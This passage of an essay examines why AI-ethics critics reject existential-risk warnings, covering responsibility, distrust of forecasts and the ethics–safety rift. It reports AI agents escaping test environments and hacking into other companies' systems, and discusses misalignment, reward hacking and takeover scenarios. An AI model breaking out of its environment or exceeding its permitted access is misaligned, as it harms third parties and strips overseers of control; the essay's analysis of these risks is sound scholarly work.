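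This is good advice about language, and anyone who warns of extinction could follow it. Instead of saying "AI might kill us", they could describe a particular kind of system, the company that built it, the networks it could reach and the damage it could do there. The warning would be longer and easier to check. It might still be false, but not because of Suchman's point about the label.

### The pause letter and the October interview

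The critics applied the same commitment to extinction warnings in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the stochastic parrots paper, replied on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In the opening summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

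At the end of their statement, which *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* reproduces, they described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and wrote that people should worry about the companies' conduct instead of imaginary "powerful digital minds". This combines the claim that the companies are accountable with the claim that such minds don't exist, but the companies could be entirely accountable even if the minds were real.

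Gebru returned to the theme on 1 October 2026, two days after President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Democracy Now! summarised her view that the executives were presenting their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. The repost by Goodman (2026) is headlined *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Gebru's quoted words are about liability, but the headline fairly reflects her wish to direct attention to the company heads.

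### Whether the warning excuses the makers

Two arguments lead from this commitment towards rejecting existential risk. One is that describing AI as an agent excuses the people who made it and, since nobody should help excuse them, people should refuse the existential warning.

In an earlier interview with The Markup, Gebru objected to calling language models intelligent, saying that such language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Ringer (2026) argues in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that AI companies would like the public to believe their tools might destroy humanity of their own volition, and that this allows the companies to "launder responsibility" to the tools. In Ringer's example, OpenAI's agents were going through routine tests in a closed environment. When some of the tests proved too hard, the agents found a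 way out and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

The evidence is mixed on whether such descriptions really excuse anyone. Elish discusses a case where the manufacturer wasn't protected. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A *New York Times* headline attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake", but the manufacturer still faced numerous lawsuits. Elish thinks one reason is that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the company's software before the public heard about it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, lists "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability, and uses the same accidents to show how responsibility gets lost when many people work on a product.

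Politicians have also taken the warnings seriously without excusing anyone. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI chief executives were predicting that their own bots would end the world while asking for an exemption from antitrust law. He proposed making them liable for whatever the bots did, in a post that Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*. The executives' own conduct is mixed evidence on whether they are trying to escape responsibility. On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei urged the UN Security Council to back international standards, which suggests they are not. Six days later Amodei was among those signing non-binding standards, which is closer to what Gebru describes.

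The argument also depends on existential warnings describing AI as an agent. Many do, but the one-sentence statement of May 2023 does not mention a machine with goals, and in a warning about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, the people held responsible are the terrorists.

Even if the critics are right on all these points, their conclusion is about how to speak and whom to blame, and it doesn't change the probability of a disaster. If a president orders a nuclear attack and the resulting war kills everyone, people are fully responsible for the extinction, but their responsibility doesn't make the war less likely. The headline of Galbraith (2026), *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, consistently combines the idea that AI could kill us with the idea that the machine would not be to blame.

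Perhaps the gap is easy to miss because "refusing" a warning can mean either declining to repeat it or disbelieving it. A scholar may have a good reason not to say that AI will decide to kill us, and then slide into thinking that AI won't kill us.

### Whether extinction needs a machine that acts alone

The other argument, which is about the world rather than how to describe it, is that existential risk from AI would require an autonomous AI, none exists, and so there is no existential risk. Gebru's remark that machine gods don't exist and the 2023 phrase about imaginary minds both suggest this reasoning, although neither she nor her co-authors set it out as a formal argument.

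The claim that the risk requires an autonomous AI is the weaker part of the argument. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks it matters little whether a very powerful system "has an operator or operates itself". He asks the reader to imagine a superintelligence that does exactly what it is told. Its obedience would be the problem if the orders came from Vladimir Putin, or from a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone. In his view, the danger is the power the technology gives to whoever, or whatever, directs it, and people who stop worrying because they have convinced themselves that machines won't go rogue have misunderstood this.

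Nielsen's mechanism is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary training could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. An easily made pandemic virus would qualify. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks that scientists will probably find some eventually and that a superintelligence would speed up the search. Researchers have already accidentally made mousepox, a disease of mice, far deadlier. He also points out that people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it absurd that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

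There are reasonable objections to this. Nielsen assumes a superintelligence, which many of the critics think is incoherent or very distant. He says he isn't giving a detailed argument for recipes for ruin, and he traces his confidence partly to a physicist's intuition about how much potential is hidden in matter. He suspects that economists tend to lack this intuition, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. And catastrophic damage isn't the same as extinction. But these objections are again about how capable the tools will become, and none of them supports the claim that only an autonomous machine could be an existential danger.

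Institutions could also do the damage without any one bad actor. Nielsen expects recipes for ruin to appear if discovery continues under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism", a phrase many of the critics could have written. A permanent tyranny would need only obedient AI. Critics who believe that power lies with companies and states cannot easily argue that only a machine acting alone could do something irreversible.

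The claim that no autonomous AI exists has also become harder to defend. By September 2026, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), and OpenAI's had got into the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme. Autonomous systems exist if "autonomous" means able to carry out a long series of steps that nobody ordered, but these incidents don't establish that they exist in the sense of having lasting final goals that no person supplied. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass a test that people had set them, though they chose the means themselves, and those means would have been a crime if a person had used them.

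Even if no autonomous AI existed today, that wouldn't rule out an existential risk, because people may still build it. Nobody had an atomic bomb in 1935, but people later built one. To rule out the risk, the critics would also have to argue that no company will build such a system, and companies are openly trying to.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more careful relative of these arguments from remarks by several experts. It allows that AI may pose an existential risk but holds that the way to deal with it is to deal with human failings. By frailty they mean limited knowledge and poor reasoning as well as vices such as recklessness, and organisations can have these failings as well as individuals. In a slightly shortened form, the argument is:

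1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to devote much money or effort to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

Keeping responsibility with people is appealing because nobody has to settle whether machines can have goals. Better testing, more careful buyers and less partisan regulators would help with sepsis tools and might also prevent an existential catastrophe.

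Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty is always necessary. They imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results become dangerous only when someone combines them. A defender can reply that combining results without checking them is itself a frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as evidence of frailty, the argument's first step is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Making it useful requires finding out which failings matter most for superintelligence, and that may require the research on takeover that is unnecessary according to the argument. Swoboda and colleagues also see no reason why society couldn't fund both kinds of work.

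They add that people may be unable to correct their failings well enough or soon enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI researchers, disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. With a superintelligence, there might be only one chance to get things right.

Charles Perrow would have had trouble with the second step, because he treated human limits as a fixed part of the problem. A scholar who follows Perrow can accept that human frailty underlies every existential risk from AI and draw the opposite conclusion, that some systems are too dangerous for frail organisations to build.

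### How blame affects prevention

The critics' best answer is that blame and probability are less separate than the nuclear example suggests, because whoever gets the blame for an accident is usually the one who has to change. If the public decides that the pilots of Flight 447 simply panicked, it has less reason to ask about the sensors, the controls or the training.

Elish's example of a self-driving car is closer to current AI. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecuting the driver would not have fixed the problems that federal investigators reported two months after the crash. They found that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and that software that might have braked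 automatically was switched off.

An inquiry that concludes that "the AI went rogue" could fail in the same way. It might lead to work on making the next model more obedient without addressing the decisions that gave this one its opportunity. In the UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation, for example, people had left the internet connection on and the cyber safeguards off. On this view, keeping responsibility with people is a safety measure, and the critics are right to insist on it.

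But if misplaced blame weakens prevention, and if, as Gebru and Ringer say, companies are now escaping blame, then a catastrophe is more likely than it would be if companies were held responsible. This answer therefore gives critics another reason to fear powerful AI, so they can't use it to dismiss that fear.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Marcus supports holding AI companies liable, but he thinks liability is pointless without suitable regulation. He objects to the growing habit, on what he calls the technolibertarian right, of treating liability as an argument against regulation. A regulator writing rules that apply before the harm has to judge how bad it could be. Even a regulator who shares all of the critics' views about responsibility therefore has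 to ask whether extinction is possible.

The regulator also has to know how the machines behave, and engineers need results like those of the UK institute's replayed test to prevent the next incident. Describing what the model did doesn't excuse the people who ran it.

### A cause or a companion

Many critics insist on holding people responsible rather than machines and also reject existential warnings about AI, but that doesn't show that one view produces the other. The commitment to human responsibility does explain why a critic might reject these warnings but accept others, which the size of the disaster couldn't explain. People cause climate change and nuclear war, so a scholar who objects to blaming machines has no reason to resist warnings about either. Gebru's willingness to call climate change existential fits this explanation. But a scholar who merely thinks language models are weak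 would also accept those warnings and reject the ones about AI.

Misuse is a better test of the responsibility explanation. A critic who objects only to blaming machines should be fairly open to the idea that a government or a cult could cause an extinction with AI's help, because people would be to blame. If the critic's objection is that the technology is too weak, they should dismiss that idea too. Hanna and Bender made no exception for human attackers when they mocked the idea of extinction by AI, which suggests that their low opinion of the technology matters more than their concern about responsibility. Blake Richards and his co-authors take misuse more seriously than a machine acting alone. That fits the responsibility explanation better, although the reasons they give are about electricity, chips and factories rather than responsibility.

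Holding people responsible for AI's harms doesn't by itself lead someone to reject existential risk. Nielsen blames institutions and still fears existential catastrophe, and Stuart Russell describes AI as an agent but blames competition and investors for the danger. Nor is this commitment necessary for scepticism, since Steven Pinker reached his by trusting engineers. The commitment could still sway scholars who are unsure.

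A critic's conclusion that rests on what machines can do should have changed at least a little as they improved during 2026, while one that rests on responsibility could stay the same even if the reasons for it changed. Gebru's hasn't visibly changed, as her Duran interview in November shows. This is only weak evidence that it rests on responsibility, because she may have looked at the new evidence and found it unimpressive, and political loyalties could also keep a view steady.

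A survey experiment could separate these possibilities more clearly. Researchers would describe the same catastrophe to sociotechnical critics and to other computer scientists, with the same facts about the system and its access to networks. Half of each group would read that the AI decided to attack, and the other half that a company had deployed a system that attacked. All participants would then estimate how likely the event was and, separately, say who was to blame. If the wording changed the critics' answers about blame but not their estimates of likelihood, the commitment would only accompany their conclusion. If reading that the AI decided to attack also lowered the critics' estimates of likelihood, but not those of the other computer scientists, the commitment would be part of the cause of that conclusion.

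## Distrust of speculation about the future

Some critics distrust speculative forecasts, so they would object to a prediction of human extinction no matter who was held responsible. For decades, scholars of technology have watched promoters predict breakthroughs that arrived late, in another form, or not at all. They have learned to ask who gains from a prediction as well as whether it is true.

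Critics make three complaints about existential forecasts, often without distinguishing between them. They say that forecasters treat a possibility as if it were a fact, that forecasts bring in money and authority whether or not they come true, and that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability that AI will cause extinction. A forecast can have one of these faults without the others, and a forecast with all three can still be correct.

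### Losing the "if"

The best-known version of the complaint that speculation treats possibilities as facts comes from *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007). Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, was writing about nanotechnology and the enhancement of human bodies and minds, and mentioned AI only in passing. He noticed that arguments in this field tended to begin with something that might happen and end with a demand for action now.

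Nordmann gives the example of ageing. If people ever learned to stop it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional statement, but he objects when it becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however far the research is from succeeding. He calls this a "foreshortening of the conditional", because it drops the "if" and presents the "then" as urgent.

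Forecasters can also lose the "if" by extrapolating a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 the devices handled 2 bits a minute, and about four years later they handled 40, or roughly five letters. According to the minutes, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann points out that on the same curve everybody could communicate faster than ever by 2025. He also doubts that any trend leads from controlling a device by concentrating to transmitting thoughts.

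He thinks such arguments rely on credulity and waste scarce ethical attention. He also argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine being something other than human, so they can't judge whether an enhanced humanity would be better off. This last argument has little force against warnings of extinction, since people can understand what it would mean for everyone to die without imagining a new kind of person.

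Nordmann's brief discussion of AI is about Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption" that could well prove false. Nordmann took Bostrom to be saying that whatever we can't rule out deserves to be taken seriously. He compared this reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. Failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely, but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. Human-level AI by 2050 is also a much less outlandish idea after the results of 2026 than it was when Nordmann called it "incredible".

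Nordmann also separates reasonable extrapolations from idle ones by asking whether the vision is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. Superintelligence passes this test easily, because companies are raising money to build it. He would still want people to question the vision instead of planning for life after it comes true, but by his own test they can't ignore it.

Nordmann's test ignores how severe an outcome would be. Airliners carry life jackets although hardly any passenger will ever need one, and this doesn't mean the airline expects the plane to land in the sea. A person who warns of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has likewise kept the "if" by stating a probability. His complaint applies to people who talk as though catastrophe were coming, but not to everyone who thinks it is worth preparing for.

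### Forecasts that raise money

The sociology of expectations is a branch of STS that studies how predictions affect what people do before anyone knows whether they are true. Researchers who share an expectation work towards it, funders pay for the work, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind. For example, Nordmann notes that the computer industry used Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace, as a roadmap, so that it came roughly true partly because engineers planned around it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, credits early work in this field with helping to persuade people who assess new technologies that expectations drive technical change.

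Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads promoters' exaggerated claims. Such critics agree with promoters that a product is all-powerful, but call it terrible instead of wonderful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which features Vinsel, applied the idea to fears that AI will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn everybody into paperclips.

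The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Its researchers complain that nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The institute argues that a goal so vague, and always said to be close, sustains investment and excuses almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, for example, dismissed the climate harm from data centres, saying that people weren't going to solve climate change anyway and AGI might.

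According to the institute, warnings of extinction have much the same effect as promises of AGI, because both make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must get them before China does. The institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed to meet even its own goals. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, driven partly by promises of new military capabilities and partly by anxiety about Japan.

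This is a plausible account of what warnings do, but it can't show whether they are true. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that an extremely powerful new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. The letter helped bring physicists money and influence, and helped start the programme that built the bomb. AI Now could fairly cite it as a case in which fear sped up what people feared, but Szilard was still right that such a bomb was possible.

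The institute is inconsistent in its distrust of forecasts. To argue that AGI is not close, it cites a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of responding AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. That is also a forecast by experts, some of whom presumably have careers that depend on other approaches.

Vinsel is harder on his own side. In a 2024 piece summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology but then study whichever emerging technology is most hyped, even when few people use it yet. On this view, a sociologist who moves into AI because everyone is talking about it is also responding to the hype.

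### An asteroid and a war

The complaint about probability doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. They give "speculative" a precise meaning, although the word sounds like an insult in everyday English.

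Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could potentially find out. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the figure reflected the limits of their measurements, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk under this definition. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, the figure mostly reflects the fact that nobody can know how events will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to settle the question in advance.

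By this definition, a speculative risk can be large and deserve immediate attention. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 because they didn't yet know whether it would hit Earth. Uncertainty about a risk is a reason to research it, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research.

The asteroid differs from AI because observing it doesn't increase the danger. *Extinction Risks from AI*, a theoretical paper from 2024, argues that collecting evidence about AI risk, even indirectly, typically means building powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one. It therefore recommends looking for theoretical ways to make progress as well. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but part of the dispute is whether those lessons apply to stronger ones. The definition also fits AI only partly. Research may be able to show whether a certain design would turn against its makers, but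 whether some company or government will build it anyway is more like the question of nuclear war.

### Why the numbers vary so much

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that extinction probabilities have no sound basis. They were challenging a standard way of making decisions, in which a planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy and picks the policy with the highest total. An outcome with value U and a 10 per cent chance of happening, for example, counts as 0.1 × U. This method only works if the probabilities have a sound basis.

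Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe don't inspire confidence. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Some of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as doom, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

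Breaking the question into steps doesn't remove the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he gave a probability to each premise of a long argument and arrived at more than 10 per cent by 2070. To see how sensitive such a method is, suppose that an argument has six premises and a forecaster gives each the same probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

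| Probability of each premise | Probability that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.07% |

Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether a premise is 50 or 70 per cent likely. If one gives all six premises 50 per cent and the other gives them all 70, their final estimates differ by a factor of more than seven. Carlsmith acknowledges that long chains of premises can bias the result, but adds that short ones can hide how many things have to be true at once. He gives numbers mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder for readers to see where they disagree with him.

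That is a good reason to publish a number, but not a good reason for a government to rely on it. Two of the critics' complaints are also in tension. They object when forecasters drop Nordmann's "if" and seem to announce the future, but they also object to the false precision of probabilities, which are the most explicit way to keep the "if" in view. A forecaster could say "I don't know", but ministers would still have to decide whether to act.

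### Eighty-one papers

The most systematic version of these complaints is a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) in *AI and Ethics*. It has a direct link to the earlier argument about nanotechnology, because Nordmann thanked Reinhard Heil for comments on his 2007 paper. The reviewers' distrust of speculation is therefore older than ChatGPT and the disputes that followed it.

Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what assumptions make AI catastrophe seem plausible in academic writing. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, for work that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI, or AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction. They found 233 records. Removing duplicates left 188, and reading the abstracts narrowed the set to 110. At least two of the three reviewers then read each paper,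 and they dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 81.

Bareis and colleagues were critical of the papers. Many defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks, and a considerable share invoked consciousness, sentience or autonomy without showing how a machine would acquire them. One paper supposed that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". Probabilities, dates and thresholds were very common. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another proposed 5 per cent as a minimum acceptable level of risk. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the writers seem objective and turn them into "experts".

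They found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, money, laws or politics that any future AI would depend on. Among the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow the growth of AI, and Leggett compared runaway AI to a market economy whose single goal is a return on capital.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. They propose that researchers turn from the worst possible outcome to how companies and states are building AI into society now. To help researchers do this, they suggest asking whether an author assumes that AI will grow exponentially, whether the argument addresses who owns the infrastructure, and whether the author has a financial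 or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

These are good questions, and a paper on existential risk that never mentions electricity deserves some suspicion. But an author could answer all of them and become more worried, because someone who looks closely at ownership and competition may well conclude that nobody in the industry can stop developing AI.

The choice of papers is a bigger problem. Bareis and colleagues assumed that the databases' standards would ensure rigorous argument, although they acknowledge that books, blogs and other publications without peer review dominate this debate. A search of indexed articles is likely to miss some of the most developed arguments, which tend to appear in books like Ord's and long reports like Carlsmith's. Bareis and colleagues admit that their search also missed critics, who "seem to publish elsewhere". The search terms "rogue" and "uncontrollable"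 probably brought in papers that treat AI as an independent agent, so it is less surprising that so many of the papers did this. Since the search ended in September 2024, it couldn't include anything written after AI agents began escaping their test environments and breaking into other companies' systems.

The review is good evidence that much of the indexed literature was weak, but poor evidence about the danger, because even eighty-one bad arguments for a claim don't make it false. Bareis and colleagues say that these futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Calling them "wishful worries" is a fairly confident judgement of that kind, but the review mostly shows that other people had not justified theirs.

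### The cost of not estimating

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities with the example of Challenger, where the engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested estimates, because doing nothing also has consequences.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a decision implies a probability. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $50 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and that the government values the loss at $100 trillion, very roughly a year of the world's output. The rule is worth its cost if

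p × ½ × $100 trillion > $50 billion,

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the rule. That is true whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the rule is behaving as if p were below one in a thousand, even if its ministers say that nobody can know.

The same formula can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomically large reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* correctly replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those figures baseless, so the reply won't persuade anyone who agrees with them.

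Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the calculation itself, because they doubt that anyone knows whether restricting AI would reduce the danger. Limiting powerful models to a few companies might leave everyone relying on the same flawed system and make a catastrophe more likely. If a restriction increases the risk, even a high probability of catastrophe can't justify it. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government can accept both arguments without deciding whether the probability of catastrophe is small.

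They therefore prefer policies that should help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Most of their proposals fit this description. One group, which includes encouraging the open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". They recommend that policymakers cautiously pursue these too, while preparing to change course.

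It's hard to see how they can recommend this without some view about which future is more likely. Being ready to change course only partly answers this, since they acknowledge elsewhere that nobody can control the spread of a model once its developer has released it. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and they may be right that concentrating AI in a few companies is the greater danger. But the recommendation relies on a rough estimate, which readers could criticise more easily if it were written down.

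### The futures that STS accepts

Sociotechnical critics work in a field with many methods for thinking about the future, so their distrust does not extend to all talk about it. Two examples are anticipatory governance, which dates from about 2008, and responsible innovation, from about 2011. In both, scientists and citizens consider where a technology might lead while there is still time to change it.

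Urueña distinguishes four ways of using a picture of the future: as a prediction, as a target to reach or avoid, as one of several possibilities to explore, or as evidence of its creators' assumptions. The founding texts of both approaches reject prediction, and one states that anticipation is not about "estimating the chances of a certain outcome". The objection is partly that such estimates are unreliable and partly that they are undemocratic, because a forecast can make a choice look like a fact and discourage people from arguing about it.

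In a 2024 *Science* editorial, *Technological risks are not the end of the world*, Jack Stilgoe objected to apocalyptic talk about AI and called for attention to more ordinary questions about how societies govern technology. He was also the lead author of a 2013 framework that defines responsible innovation as "taking care of the future". These positions are consistent because Stilgoe wants people to think about the future but doesn't want scientists to tell them what it will be.

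A group of engineers, nurses and officials could use these methods to work through a scenario in which AI helps cause a global collapse. They might learn which decisions would lead to the collapse and who could refuse to make them. But they wouldn't get a probability, and they would have trouble saying how much money the problem deserves compared with others.

The field also has an argument for acting early. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that STS scholars still cite. While a technology is new, people can change it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. An existential catastrophe would be the extreme case, because by the time the outcome was fully known, nobody could act on it. Scholars who accept his argument therefore can't insist on proof of the risk before acting.

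Nordmann is stricter about speculation than most of his colleagues. In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he accepts that firefighters should train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station, because versions of such accidents have already happened in our world. He denies that anyone can anticipate a radically different world. Its inhabitants would have grown up with the new technology and might judge it by values we don't share, so it would be paternalistic to judge it on their behalf. He also warns that focusing on the distant future makes people miss what is happening now. His example is fracking, which surprised energy experts who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

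Unlike the critics who call climate change existential but not AI, Nordmann applies his rule to both. He accepts projections of rising sea levels as extensions of present trends, but says a catastrophically changed climate would be a new era that nobody can know in advance. This is admirably consistent, but his argument about values fails for extinction, which would leave nobody whose judgement we might be pre-empting. Some dangers of AI now also fall into the category he accepts. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers is now something that happens in the world we know, and people can train for worse versions of it.

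### Two philosophers of doom

Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy are severe critics of technology, yet both argue for paying more attention to the worst forecasts. Neither belongs to STS in the narrow sense, but Nordmann draws on Dupuy's work in both of his papers.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had given people the power to affect the distant future without the knowledge to predict how. He concluded that they should give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. In his view, nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as they might with their own money, because it isn't theirs to lose. He proposed that, when a possible outcome is this bad, people should decide as if it were certain, which reverses Descartes's proposal to treat whatever is doubtful as if it were false.

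Jonas does almost exactly what Nordmann complains about, but he does it openly. He knows the catastrophe is only possible and gives a moral reason for acting as though it were certain.

Dupuy, a French philosopher, took the idea further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". He argued that people often know a catastrophe is possible but don't really believe it, so they act only after it has happened. He proposed treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that people will find it real enough to do everything they can to avoid it. If they succeed, the forecast will have been false, but Dupuy accepts this because it will have been useful.

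A serious weakness of their advice is that it gives no way to choose between two prophecies of doom. Someone who fears superintelligence will want to keep powerful models in a few hands, while someone who fears tyranny or a single point of failure will want to spread them widely. Under Jonas's rule, both should act as if their fear were certain. To decide between them, a government still has to estimate how likely each disaster is.

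Still, Jonas and Dupuy show that distrust of technology, or of confident predictions about it, does not naturally lead to dismissing existential risk. Like Nordmann, Jonas starts from our ignorance about the future, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about what to do.

Sociotechnical scholars accept climate projections and write scenarios of their own, but they object to forecasts in which experts announce a number, AI drives events, and everyone else can only prepare. Bareis and colleagues are fairly even-handed, since their examples of dubious calculation include a paper that puts the risk at only 0.05 per cent if AI develops in a certain way.

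Distrust of speculation better explains why a critic would decline to estimate the chance of extinction than why one would deny the danger. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee where a technology will lead should be equally suspicious of claims that AI will threaten humanity and claims that it never will.

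## The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Many critics are much harder on people who predict an AI catastrophe than on people who rule one out. Distrust of forecasts doesn't explain this difference. The reason may be partly political. Most of the warnings come from AI safety, a research community that competes for money, recruits and government attention with AI ethics, where many of the critics work.

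### How the two communities formed

AI safety began with philosophical arguments about machines more intelligent than people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into problems that engineers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. The field also drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and treats preventing extinction as a priority.

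AI ethics started from harms that had already happened. Researchers found that software treated some groups worse than others, and they asked who should be held responsible. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to suspect that its makers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher asks whose interests the objective served.

The communities also had different backers and meeting places. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped start Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, while Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became a major supporter of AI safety. Ethics researchers had their own conference, FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency.

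Bristow and colleagues describe a moral difference that would remain even if both sides agreed on the probabilities. Safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Two people could therefore both put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and still disagree about how to spend the next million dollars.

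The two sides also resent each other. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the stochastic parrots paper. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that companies punished people for raising algorithmic harms and now invest in the safety side's concerns, or at least pay lip service to them. Safety researchers complain that critics call language models "spicy autocorrect" and compare fear of AI to a religion instead of answering arguments. They worry that working only on present harms may be futile if a much larger disaster is coming.

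### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI ethics and AI safety. They collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences had published between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled authors "pure" if all their keywords came from one side and "mixed" otherwise. Among authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community.

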